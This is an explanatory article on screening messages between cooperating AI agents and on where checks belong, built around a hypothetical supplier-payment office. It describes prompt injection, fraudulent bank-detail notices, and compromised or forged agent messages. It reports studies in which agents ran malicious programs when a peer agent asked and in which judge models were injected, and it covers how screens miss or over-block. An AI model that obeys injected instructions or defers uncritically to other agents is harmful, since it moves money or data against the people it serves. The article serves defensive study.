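# Screening messages between AI agents and sorting agents by trust: where checks belong and what they miss

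## Why does a message between two agents need a check?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. It reviews the task so far, picks an action such as searching the web, opening a file or sending an email, then reads the result and picks the next action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also defines an agent as keeping state from one turn to the next and being able to change its surroundings, through tools or by writing to other agents.

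Developers often split a long job among several agents. An orchestrator divides the task, delegates the parts and combines the results. A subagent works on a part that another agent has delegated to it. A handoff is any transfer of content from one agent to another, including a delegated task, a returned result or an entry in a shared memory that other agents read later. Splitting the work lets each agent do a small job with few tools. But it also means that outside text can reach agents that never open an email or a web page, and that it reaches them in another agent's words.

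Two kinds of defence deal with this. A boundary screen inspects a message at a handoff, or where outside content enters, before the receiver uses it. Trust tiers assign each agent or piece of data a level that determines what it may influence. Both are useful mainly because language models can't reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from instructions in someone else's document.

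### Four agents and two emails

A hypothetical company uses four agents to pay its suppliers. A reader opens supplier emails and reports their contents, an analyst matches invoices to purchase orders, an orchestrator coordinates the work, and a payer, the only agent that can send money, makes the payments. Normally, when an invoice arrives, the reader passes on the amount and account number, the analyst finds the matching order, the orchestrator approves the payment, and the payer sends it.

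Suppose two malicious emails arrive. Message A openly instructs the recipient to pay an invoice at once. Message B says only that the supplier's bank details have changed, and gives a new account number. The statement is false and the account belongs to a thief. Message B contains no instruction, but it does harm if the recipient believes it, and real suppliers do send such notices when they change banks.

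Neither sender can reach the payer. Each can reach the reader, though, and the reader's job is to pass on what suppliers write.

### One stream of text

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models lack a defence that databases have against injected commands. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which deliver the form's contents separately from the command, so the database engine can never run those contents as commands. A language model receives the developer's instruction and a stranger's document as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next token from it. He doubts that anyone will ever fix this vulnerability completely, as programmers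 could with SQL injection.

Prompt injection is text that exploits this to get a model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when the attacker puts it in content the model will read. In David C's example of an indirect injection, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives an example closer to the payment office. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, one email contains an order to forward files, and the model processes the request and the order in the same context. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the general failure "instruction boundary collapse". Message A is an indirect prompt injection. Message B, strictly speaking,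 is not an injection, because it contains no instruction.

Developers try to draw the missing boundary by wrapping each stretch of text in a tag that marks its role, such as the system's rules, the user's request, or the output of a tool. They also train models to give system rules more weight than user requests and to treat tool output as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags work. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. They then applied the classifier to text whose style didn't match its tag. In one model, the style mostly overrode the tag, and text that sounded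 like a user but sat inside a tool tag registered as 87.6% user and 9.3% tool.

This confusion also mattered for behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

A second result from Ye and colleagues explains why good scores on standard tests may mislead. When they hid an ordinary fake user command in a web page, the attack succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on most of the models they tested, and 26% of the time on one small model. When they added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70%. In their view, the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to register where text came from. The attacked models all came from OpenAI, so the exact figures may not carry over to other developers' models. If they are right about the cause, an agent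 that rejects Message A because it looks like a known attack may accept the same request in a handoff, after another agent has reworded it.

### The confused deputy

Computer security called half of this problem the "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let it overwrite the company's billing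 information.

Hardy says the problem is that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the operators and some from the user, but no way to specify which to use for a given file. He does not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which was correct when it was written. His preferred fix is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user could then give the compiler only rights the user already held.

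A component is a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to misuse its own. The payer fits this description because it is allowed to send money and the supplier's email is not. A check that covers only the payer's permission to pay will pass every time.

David C thinks the confused deputy is a better comparison for language models than SQL. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" because its confusion comes from how it reads, which changing permissions can't fix. Designers can still limit the harm a confused model causes. The problem is worse with several agents in a row than it was for Tymshare's compiler, which took the file name directly from the user. The payer is two or three handoffs away from the supplier's email, and the request reaches it under the orchestrator's name.

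### Outside content, compromised agents and forged messages

People tend to run together three quite different ways in which a message between agents can go wrong.

Outside content can steer an honest agent. The reading agent opens Message A and either obeys it or copies it into its report, where the next agent may obey it. The attacker controls only one email. Message B also steers an honest agent, but with a false claim rather than an instruction.

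An agent may already be compromised, meaning that an attacker steers its outputs, usually through something it has read. If an earlier email has compromised the reader, the reader can still write a report in its usual format, saying that the invoice is in order and the account number is correct. The report need not contain any of the original email. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) starts its tests from a similar situation. In one case, an orchestrator must consult two subagents, each displaying a model name, and one of them has instructions to disregard a risk. The name can affect which subagent the orchestrator consults and how much authority it hands over. The failures had consequences when the risky subagent received part of the task, checked its own work, had its advice adopted or carried out the action itself.

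A message can also be forged or altered even when every agent is honest. Someone with access to the shared memory could write an entry under the orchestrator's name, or change one digit of an account number between the analyst and the payer. A compromised agent can forge messages too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes one that labels its own output as the work of a security auditor, which succeeds because the system accepts an agent's stated identity without cryptographic proof.

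*ClawSafety* (2026) summarises *Agents of Chaos*, a red-teaming exercise by Shapira and colleagues in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to subvert agents connected to real Discord and email accounts. They recorded identity spoofing, memory tampering and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. The agents had no reliable way to tell their owner's instructions from anyone else's.

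The threats are worth keeping apart because a remedy for one can be useless against another. Inspecting the wording of an email may well stop Message A at the mailbox, but inspection is much less useful once the reader is compromised and writes reports that look normal. Proof of origin would expose the forged entry in the shared memory, but not a false report that the reader really sent.

### Counting successes and mistakes

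Most of the evidence in this field comes as one of three rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successful attacks}}{\text{attempted attacks}}$$

Each study sets its own goal for the attack, so two rates with the same name can measure different things. In the payment office, the natural goal is getting money into the thief's account. A study that also counted transfers the payer drafted but never sent would report a higher rate for the same system.

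The other two rates describe a check. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags or blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) ran a check on agents' plans over 250 runs of harmless tasks and reports four false alarms, all on plans where the check mistook cautious phrases, such as a reminder to verify the user's permission, for signs of danger.

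Even a low false-positive rate can create a lot of work. Suppose the invented company receives 10,000 emails a month, ten of them malicious, and screens them with a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10%. On average, the screen stops nine of the ten malicious emails and about a hundred good ones. Someone then has to go through about 109 flagged emails to find the nine, and one malicious email gets through. That email's attack may still fail, because the analyst or the payer may refuse the request. How often they refuse depends on how an agent treats requests from other agents.

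### When the request comes from a colleague

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed early on that an injected instruction can copy itself from agent to agent, so a single poisoned email, PDF or web page could take over a chain of agents that had never read it. GPT-4o ignored the attack more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but carried it out more competently when the attack succeeded.

The best-known test of trust between agents is by Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. The current version covers 18 models that were available in July 2025, among them GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The goal was always to get an agent to install and run a malicious program, and the request reached the agent by three routes:

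| Route of the malicious request | Models that ran the program at least once |
|---|---|
| Directly, in the user's prompt | 17 of 18 |
| Hidden in a document that the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 |
| From a peer agent that had read such a document | 18 of 18 |

People quote the last row, specifically the three models that make it differ from the row above. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had refused the request when it came from a document, and Llama 4 had refused it from both a document and the user. All three ran the program when another agent asked. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply laxer rules to them than to people.

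That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. A model counted as vulnerable if the attack worked at least once across six prompts with up to three runs each, so "18 of 18" does not mean that the attack always worked. The most effective single prompt did reach an attack success rate of 100% by the peer route, against 77.8% for the best prompt by the document route. The agents also had only minimal security instructions. More importantly, the peer route changed two things besides the sender. The second agent's whole job was to execute what the first one sent it, and it received the command without the pleading and pressure that surrounded it in the original prompt. The second agent may have trusted its peer, or it may have seen nothing suspicious in the bare command. The experiment can't separate these explanations, though the difference hardly matters to someone designing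 a payment system, since the money is sent either way.

In a smaller follow-up in the same paper, the team gave three of the models a tool meant only for testing network connections in place of the open command line. The direct and document attacks still worked, but the peer attack failed on all three because the second agent picked out the network address it needed and dropped the rest of the message. When the team substituted a tool that has an option for running other programs, the peer attack worked again on all three. The models and the trust between them were the same in both tests, so the difference came from what the tool could do.

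These models are now old, and no one seems to have repeated the test directly on newer ones, though related work appeared in 2026. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's screen, found that attacks on the same model consistently succeeded more often inside a multi-agent framework than when the model ran on its own. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), by Paul and Nandy, lists 14 routes of attack specific to multi-agent systems.

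*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) is the closest thing to an update, and it tested commercial coding agents almost as sold. In one set-up, Claude Opus 5 was the orchestrator and had to delegate to subagents running Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. An explicit instruction planted for automated readers failed everywhere, which is a change from 2025. But another failure appeared when the orchestrator delegated the reading to the weaker model, and not when it read the material itself. If that pattern holds more widely, an open order like Message A has become the easier case for current models, and a strong orchestrator gives little protection when a weaker model reads the incoming messages.

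## What does a screen do with a message?

A boundary screen takes in a message, usually with information about its sender and recipient, and returns a verdict. The simplest screens look names up in a table, and the most elaborate are designed to predict what the message would do to the other agents. A screen that analyzes a message's meaning in more depth can catch more, but it takes more computation to run, and an attacker's wording can mislead any screen that interprets language.

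### From route tables to simulations

A route check needs only the names of the sender and the receiver. Code looks the pair up in a table of permitted routes and delivers or rejects the message without reading it. In the payment office, the table would let the reader write to the analyst but not to the payer, so a reader that had obeyed Message A couldn't order a payment directly. But both emails can still travel in the reader's normal report, which uses a permitted route.

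A format check compares the message with a template that sets its allowed fields, the type of value in each, and the message's maximum length. *LLM-X* (2026), an exchange through which people's personal agents negotiate, puts each message in a typed envelope that a gateway validates before delivery. *MASBench* (2026), which studies cooperation rather than security, goes further by having code build most of the message. The model writes only one short sentence freely, and code rejects quantities or coordinates that the evidence doesn't support.

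If the reader's template has fields only for an invoice number, an amount and an account number, Message A's order to pay at once fits none of them. Message B fits the template, since a thief's account number is as well formed as a supplier's. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much harm a well-formed message can do. The experiment froze one agent's messages, then delivered either the real message or a placebo in the same format to teams of four agents. A check on format alone would have treated both messages alike. On tasks that the team could complete without the message, real messages raised rule violations by 16.4 percentage points over the placebo. The tasks were synthetic and allowed a single action, so the figure is weak evidence about real deployments.

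Separating instructions from data takes a model that has learned what an instruction looks like. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to label each token in a tool's output as part of an instruction to an AI or not. The system deletes the instruction tokens and passes on the rest. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office-style tasks and 629 attack cases, the better of their two versions cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 34.67% to 3.48%.

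The classifier would probably catch Message A if the email addressed the company's software, and miss it if the email read like a request to someone in accounts, because it is meant to ignore instructions to people. In one of its training examples, an email asks a man called John to pay money into the sender's bank account, then adds a note ordering an AI assistant to forward his bank statements, and only the note is labelled. Message B contains nothing for the classifier to label. *PARSE* (2026) raises the same difficulty for attacks written as ordinary professional text, and reports no known test of whether this kind of tagging catches them.

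A cruder rule does catch Message B. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) removes any claim in incoming data that a payee's account has changed, together with the new account. The rule cannot recognise a genuine notice, so it would also delete the new details of every supplier that really had changed banks.

In a more advanced screen, a language model judges the message against a description of the sender's and receiver's roles and returns a verdict with a reason. If the reader's job is only to report what emails contain, the judge can flag "pay this invoice at once" as outside that role, even when the wording is polite. But reporting a change of bank details is within the role, so the judge may pass a false one. The company could instruct the judge to flag all such changes, but distinguishing a false one from a true one takes evidence from outside the message, such as a call to the number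 already on file.

The most ambitious kind of check estimates a message's effect before delivery. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a pilot in which an attack entered a team of six agents through one agent's tools. The combined state of the system moved 51.78% from its normal value, but no single agent's state moved more than 3.00%, so a check on one agent at a time might well have missed the attack.

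SAIGuard doesn't run the agents to see what happens. It works with vectors, in roughly these steps:

1. An embedding model turns each agent's role, memory, tools and history into a vector, and does the same with the incoming message, which it attaches to the recipient.
2. A graph neural network spreads the message's influence along the links between agents, with each of its two layers standing in for a round of conversation.
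3. A decoder, trained only on harmless runs, tries to reconstruct the resulting states. It does this badly when a state is unlike anything in its training, so a large error suggests an abnormal message.

The cut-off comes from the errors in harmless runs:

$$\tau = m + k \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

Here $m$ is the median error, MAD is the median distance of the errors from $m$, and $k$ sets the sensitivity (Shi and colleagues use 3). SAIGuard flags the message if any agent's error, or the whole system's, exceeds its own cut-off.

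Across four types of attack and four arrangements of eight agents, mostly running GPT-4o-mini, the defence cut average attack success from 34.62% to 5.37%. The best of six rival defences, all of which act only after an agent has produced harmful output, cut it to 16.51%. It is unclear how much the simulation step contributed. When Shi and colleagues removed it, the detection F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of hazardous messages caught, fell only from 98.68% to 95.95%. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing messages with harmless traffic. In the tests, the defence also replaced malicious prompts with benign versions, which a company that receives a malicious email would not have. This substitution may help explain why task accuracy rose from 63.78% to 89.83%.

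Message A would probably stand out if harmless traffic contained few orders to pay. Whether Message B would stand out depends on the training runs. If they included genuine notices of new bank details, a false notice would look normal, and if they didn't, SAIGuard might flag both genuine and false ones. SAIGuard flags messages that differ from harmless traffic, whether or not they are false. It does catch some misleading content, and its largest gain was against memory poisoning, where attack success fell from 51.16% to 3.36%.

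### After a flag

Blocking, the obvious response to a suspicious message, can prevent agents from completing most of their ordinary tasks. Das and colleagues also tested a detector that stops the agent whenever a tool's output looks suspicious. No attack succeeded, but when there was no attack, GPT-4o completed only 7.22% of its tasks with the detector, compared with 69.07% without it. A block can also damage the work without stopping it. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), which presents a screening system from Oracle, describes a case in which a rival guard blocked an internal message carrying a harmless database result. The agent at the end of the chain still sent its email, but the email said that the data were unavailable.

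Redaction removes the suspicious part of a message and delivers the rest, so a false positive removes a few words instead of the whole message. *ResumeShield* (2026), a defence for automated CV screening, leaves a marker wherever it deletes text so that someone can audit the deletion. Without a marker, the analyst in the payment office might take a report with a missing account number for a complete one.

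Another option is to deliver every message with a warning attached. Kachuee and colleagues compared two defences that do this for all untrusted input, whether or not anything has flagged it. The first encloses the text in marks and tells the receiving agent to treat it as data. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent, this cut overall attack success from 27.1% to 9.0%, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. The second adds a reminder of the original task after the text, and cut attack success only to 26.3%. The first defence's effect varied widely between benchmarks, with attack success falling from 34.5% to 0.7% on one but only from 24.0% to 22.1% on another.

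A screen can also return the message to the agent with an explanation and let it try again. Lim and colleagues do this with refused actions, asking the agent to repeat the call using values from the user's own request. This suits an honest agent that has picked up a bad instruction. If an attacker steers the agent, the attacker may learn from the explanation what to change, and Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their system's feedback to develop stronger attacks. SAIGuard has the sender rewrite a message that someone altered in transit, which makes sense only because that sender is honest.

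For Message B, the best response is probably to ask a person, who can phone the supplier. Such requests take up people's attention, as the 109 flagged emails a month in the earlier example suggest, and there is little evidence here on how well asking a person works. MAS-Guard can pause an action for approval, but its tests had nobody to give approval, so paused actions never ran.

A screen can also deliver every message and only record what it would otherwise have done, as MAS-Guard does in its "shadow" mode. A company could run a new screen this way for a month and count its false positives before letting it block anything.

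### What to keep from the screen

A model that judges messages reads the attacker's text, which can include instructions aimed at the judge. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening genetic designs, tested such an injection on two open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, that had refused or flagged the designs. With the injection added, they allowed the designs in 16 of 24 trials. Rewording the request without an injection changed neither model's decision. The trials are few, but the contrast with BioFirewall's own rule-based screen doesn't depend on the sample size. That screen's code decides from the structured design alone, so embedded instructions can't affect the decision.

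Much of the trouble comes from how developers build the judge's prompt. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) describes the usual method as pasting the untrusted text into a template beside the judge's own instructions. It cites an earlier finding that very short, almost meaningless answers can make such a judge return a pass. Delimiters help only if the sender can't imitate them, so ResumeShield removes any copies of its markers from a CV before adding the real ones.

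A safer plan is to withhold text that the judge doesn't need. SPILLWAY's policy check, which is code outside the model, decides whether a proposed action may go ahead, and the judge reviews only the actions that this check refuses. The judge approves an action only if the user's task implies the recipient and the user asked for that action and content. It sees the user's task and the proposed call, but not the email that led to the call. If the recipient or account appears in text that the system has already removed as an injection, the system doesn't consult the judge. When Lim and colleagues turned off the removal of injections, the judge approved a transfer to the attacker's account on a task that asked the agent to pay a bill.

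Das and colleagues instead limit what the screen can do with the text. Their classifier must read everything, so they chose a 279-million-parameter model that labels tokens and can't follow instructions. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses a riskier method. It gives a general language model the user's request, the tool's name and the full untrusted text, and prompts it to return a cleaned version. The user's request helps the model keep what is relevant, but it could follow instructions hidden in the text, just like the model it protects.

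A check can miss a problem when text is withheld from it. MAS-Guard's check on proposed actions leaves a call's arguments out of the fields that describe the call. For a payment, those arguments are the amount and the account, although earlier messages in the history may still contain them. The check judges only whether the user wanted this kind of action, so it doesn't assess where the money is going, which is the only thing wrong with a payment based on Message B.

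### MAS-Guard, step by step

MAS-Guard combines most of these checks in one system. Its owner first writes an Agent Charter for each role, a contract that sets out the agent's objective, the formats it may receive and send, and the classes of content that must not appear, such as passwords or web addresses. The charter also describes permitted or prohibited topics in ordinary language and lists capabilities, such as running code, that are allowed or forbidden. The owner then configures the Control Plane, which assigns each running agent a charter, lists the permitted routes, and sets the response to each kind of violation.

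In the payment office, it would handle a supplier's email like this.

The reader fetches the email with a tool. Before the text reaches the reader's model, a local layer called A-Guard intercepts it and uses a separate model, Gemma-4-26B, to check whether the content is acting as a live instruction to the assistant. If so, A-Guard blocks it. Doubtful cases pass, because Kachuee and colleagues tuned the checks to keep false positives at or below 1% on their development data. A-Guard may well block Message A, but it lets Message B through.

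The reader then sends its report to the analyst. The Control Plane finds the charters of both agents and looks up the route. If the route is open, the Control Plane checks the report against what the reader may send and the analyst may receive. Code checks the format and the capabilities in use. Pattern scanners or classifiers look for prohibited content, and a model judges whether the topic is allowed. Message B passes again unless a charter prohibits changes to bank details.

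Finally, the payer proposes a payment. A-Guard skips tools that the developer has marked as read-only, but the payment tool isn't read-only, so a model judges whether the payment fits what the user wanted. If it doesn't, A-Guard pauses the payment for approval. The user wanted to pay a supplier's invoice, so the payment based on Message B goes out.

When several checks disagree, the strictest response applies. From strictest to least strict, the responses are block, ask for confirmation, return feedback, and allow. The owner can also set a deadline for the checks. If they run past it, the current version cancels them and lets the message through, so a slow enough screen would not protect the payment office.

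This sequence requires access to the loop in which each agent runs, because MAS-Guard needs to intercept inputs and tool calls before they take effect. It doesn't need to see the model's weights or hidden reasoning. Agents built with common developer kits offer that access. Third-party agents that only accept requests and return answers don't, and Kachuee and colleagues call them opaque. If the company rented its analyst from another firm, MAS-Guard could check the messages going in and coming out, but the company couldn't attach A-Guard to the analyst.

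### What the tests measured

Kachuee and colleagues ran MAS-Guard on six benchmarks. These are the attack success rates with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent:

| Benchmark | Agents | What the attacker wants | No guard | MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | Several | To hijack or disrupt a task, or extract information | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| TAMAS | Several | To trigger a harmful tool or mislead the team | 7.6% | 2.5% |
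| AgentLeak | Several | To leak private data | 23.1% | 5.0% |
| OmniLeak | Several | To extract database records | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| OverThink | One | To make the model waste effort on reasoning | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | One | To run a malicious tool | 44.6% | 13.2% |
| All six, weighted by number of cases | | | 27.1% | 4.8% |

The overall reduction was 82.3% for GPT-5.6-Terra, 86.3% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B and 71.5% for xAI's Grok-4.3. None of the eight other defences in the comparison had a lower overall attack success rate on any of the three models. Grok-4.3 remained the most exposed, and 26.6% of attacks on ACIArena still succeeded against it.

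A guard that blocked everything would score zero on this measure, so the team added a utility criterion. They measured each unguarded model's performance on harmless tasks and calculated a 95% confidence interval. A guard passes if the model still scores at or above the bottom of that interval with the guard in place. MAS-Guard passed with all three models. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the score fell from 50.0% to 48.4%, just above the threshold of about 47.9%. The criterion allows a small loss in performance, and it covers only tasks with no attack under way. An agent might resist an attack and still abandon its task, as happened in one of the team's examples.

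MAS-Guard's headline figures are weaker evidence about messages between agents than its name suggests. More than half of the attack cases come from OverThink and Agent Security Bench, which each test a single agent and so involve no handoffs between agents. These two benchmarks account for about four-fifths of the overall reduction with GPT-5.6-Terra. The share is about half with Grok-4.3, because OverThink never succeeded against that model even without MAS-Guard. FIDES, a rival that hides untrusted text from the planning agent, beat MAS-Guard on ACIArena and AgentLeak with all three models, though FIDES's overall utility fell below the threshold each time.

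The charters also drew on good information. A coding agent wrote them using each benchmark's documentation and sample cases that the team kept out of the test. Each AgentLeak case had its own charter, which listed the fields that the agents could and couldn't disclose. An owner who knows the business might write something equally precise, but many charters will be vaguer. All these results come from the system's developers, who also had to reconstruct OmniLeak because its code and data weren't available.

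### Which check caught what

The team then switched parts of MAS-Guard off. "Local" means A-Guard, "deterministic" covers the coded checks on routes, formats and capabilities, and "semantic" is the model that judges messages against the charters. The figures are again attack success rates with GPT-5.6-Terra:

| Checks switched on | Agent Security Bench | ACIArena | All six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
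| None | 44.6% | 24.0% | 27.1% |
| Local | 15.0% | 23.8% | 7.8% |
| Deterministic | 44.7% | 22.3% | 26.4% |
| Semantic | 36.6% | 12.0% | 21.7% |
| Local and semantic | 14.2% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| All three | 13.2% | 11.0% | 4.8% |

The local and semantic checks catch different attacks. Agent Security Bench plants instructions in what a single agent reads. On that benchmark, the local checks cut the attack success rate to 15.0%, while the semantic checks alone left it at 36.6%. On ACIArena, where attacks spread between agents, the local checks barely lowered the rate and the semantic checks halved it.

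In one TAMAS case, an agent had the task of preparing a quiz for one student. An attacker posing as a director of e-learning widened the request to every student's individual records. The local checks let the request through, and so did the format and capability checks, since the agents were using a tool they were allowed to use. The semantic check blocked it because the charter didn't authorise that use. The semantic check can also block harmless requests, as it did in an AgentLeak case where the requested document contained only the permitted fields.

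The deterministic checks barely changed the totals. Most of the attacks used permitted routes and valid formats, and there was little for these checks to catch in the two single-agent benchmarks. They still caught an attempt on ACIArena to make an agent write code that reported to a remote server, because the message contained a web address and the charter prohibited those. They also take little compute, and persuasive wording can't get a message past a route table, so the low score is a poor reason to leave them out.

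All of this assumes that the orchestration layer, the software that runs the agents and carries their messages, is trustworthy and that MAS-Guard can observe and intercept what passes through it. Kachuee and colleagues exclude messages sent through other channels and attacks on that software. They also concede that an opaque agent may use tools or corrupt its own memory without any sign in the messages it receives or sends. If the rented analyst could send money itself, any payment it reported would already have gone out by the time a screen checked its reply.

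## Where should the checks go?

A company can rarely screen every message between its agents with equal care, because each check by a language model takes time and money and also stops some harmless messages. So the company has to choose where to put the checks, and that choice depends mainly on what information is available at each place.

### Seven places to check

Suppose a finance manager starts the payment office's week by telling the orchestrator to pay the invoices that are due. Between that instruction and a payment, code can intercept content at seven points:

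| Place | Information available there | Information missing there |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The manager's own words, before any agent rewords them | Both malicious emails, which arrive by another route |
| Tool results | The supplier's original email, with its sender's address and any hidden text | What the agents will do with it |
| Delegation | The task that one agent is giving another, alongside the manager's request | What the subagent will read while it works |
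| Returned results | The subagent's report and a record of everything it did | Whether the supplier's claims are true |
| Writes to shared memory | Which agent is adding an entry, and from what source | Who will use the entry, and for what |
| Reads from shared memory | The question that the entry is about to answer | The original email, unless someone kept it |
| Final action | The exact amount and account number | How the account number got there, unless something recorded it |

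Message A, the open order to pay, exists in its original form only in the tool result. A check there can use the wording, the sender's address and anything hidden in the formatting, but most of that evidence is lost once the reader summarizes the message. A check at the final action has the exact account that will receive the money, but often no history.

Shared memory needs one check when an agent saves information and another when an agent looks it up, because time can pass between the two. In March, the reader might save the bank details from Message B, the false notice of a new account, and the payer might look them up in April. A screen on April's handoffs between agents would find nothing, because none of those messages is malicious.

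### The case for checking the payment

The classic argument for checking at the end comes from Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may misread the file, software may miscopy it, the processor may briefly fail, the network may drop or change data, and either computer may crash halfway. A designer could reinforce every one of these steps. Or the program could do the following:

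1. Store a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, with the original.
2. Copy the file in the ordinary way.
3. Read the copy back from the second computer's disk, recalculate the checksum and compare the two.
4. Declare the transfer complete if they match, and start again if they don't.

The final comparison catches a fault in any of the steps, including faults nobody thought of. The program needs this comparison however reliable the network is, since the network can't detect a bad disk. Making the network more reliable therefore reduces the number of retries but doesn't make the result any more correct.

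Saltzer and colleagues describe a case at M.I.T., where several local networks passed data through gateway computers. The system verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, and programmers assumed this made transmission reliable. But nothing protected the data while it sat inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The owners had to compare the files with old printed listings by hand.

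Agents are a lot like those gateways. A screen at each handoff inspects what travels between agents, but a compromised reader changes the content internally and then sends a normal-looking report. A check on the payment covers that failure and every other failure upstream.

The comparison is imperfect because the file program has an original to check against, and the payer may not. If the company keeps a list of suppliers' account numbers that the agents can't edit, code can check each proposed payment against it and reject one based on Message B. The code will also reject a payment to a supplier that really has changed banks, and someone will have to phone. Without such a list, a check can only judge whether the payment looks reasonable, and a payment based on Message B does. The file program can also safely retry a bad copy, but a bank transfer may be impossible to recall, so the check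 has to come before the money moves.

### The case for checking earlier

Saltzer and colleagues still saw a use for the earlier checks. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file that takes a hundred messages arrives whole only about 37% of the time, and a long file might need a huge number of attempts. Some checking inside the network avoids many of those retries, though it doesn't guarantee that the file arrives whole. They treat it as a way to improve performance, so how much to do is an engineering trade-off. In the payment office, stopping Message A at the mailbox saves the analyst from looking for an order that doesn't exist.

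That reasoning assumes accidental faults, and attacks make early checks more valuable. In *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design*, Clark and Blumenthal (2011) revisit the 1984 argument, which Clark co-wrote, with trust as the main question. They point out that the 1984 argument took it for granted that the computers at the ends were reliable and trusted each other. People now receive email from senders they don't trust. A virus may exploit a weakness in the receiving computer before that computer's virus checker detects it, so checking at a mail server on the way can be safer. The server can also compare mail going to many recipients, which makes spam easier to recognise. Clark and Blumenthal conclude that a check tends to end up wherever it works most reliably and efficiently, which may or may not be the end.

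An agent that has read Message A is in the same position as the computer that has received the virus. An attacker who gains control of the orchestrator could also make it email the supplier list to a stranger or write a misleading summary for the finance manager, and a check on payments covers neither. Saltzer and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always obvious where the end is. If the manager reads the agents' report and makes the payments by hand, the agents take no final action for code to inspect, so the report itself needs checking.

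Both sides of the argument depend on some part of the system being trustworthy. Clark and Blumenthal note that if no part is reliable, careful design is either very costly or essentially impossible. In the payment office, the trusted part could be the list of accounts and the code that reads it. If the agents can edit the list, Message B may lead one of them to change it first, and the fraudulent payment will then match it.

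### Both ends of a handoff in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a commercial product with checks in several of these places. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worries that users stop reading them. Auto mode lets models make most of these decisions instead.

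The first check is on tool results. A probe scans web pages, files and command output for text that seems designed to take over the agent. If it finds any, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning for the agent to treat the content as suspect and follow the user's request.

The second check covers the agent's actions, except those that can do little damage or are easy to review later, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A classifier running on the model Sonnet 4.6 decides whether each remaining action may go ahead. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action, and removes tool results because hostile text arrives in them. Including both made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The classifier missed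 the fewest of these when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that if the agent acts on a job number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the number in a query or made it up. A payer with this design would have the same problem with Message B, because the classifier would receive the new account number without the email it came from. The classifier might still block the payment, since its instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. But most account numbers in a payment office don't come from the manager's instructions, so such a strict rule could block much of the ordinary work.

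The same classifier runs at both ends of a handoff to a subagent. Anthropic added the outbound check because the subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction in the place of a user's message, so a classifier watching the subagent would treat the task as authorised. If Message A had led the orchestrator to tell the payer to pay an invoice, the payment would look like what the user wanted. When the orchestrator delegates the task, the classifier can still compare it with the manager's actual words and block it.

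The return check deals with a subagent that started with a proper task and then read something malicious. It reviews the subagent's full history of actions, so it doesn't depend on the subagent's own account. But if the check finds a problem, it only adds a security warning before the results, which the orchestrator still receives.

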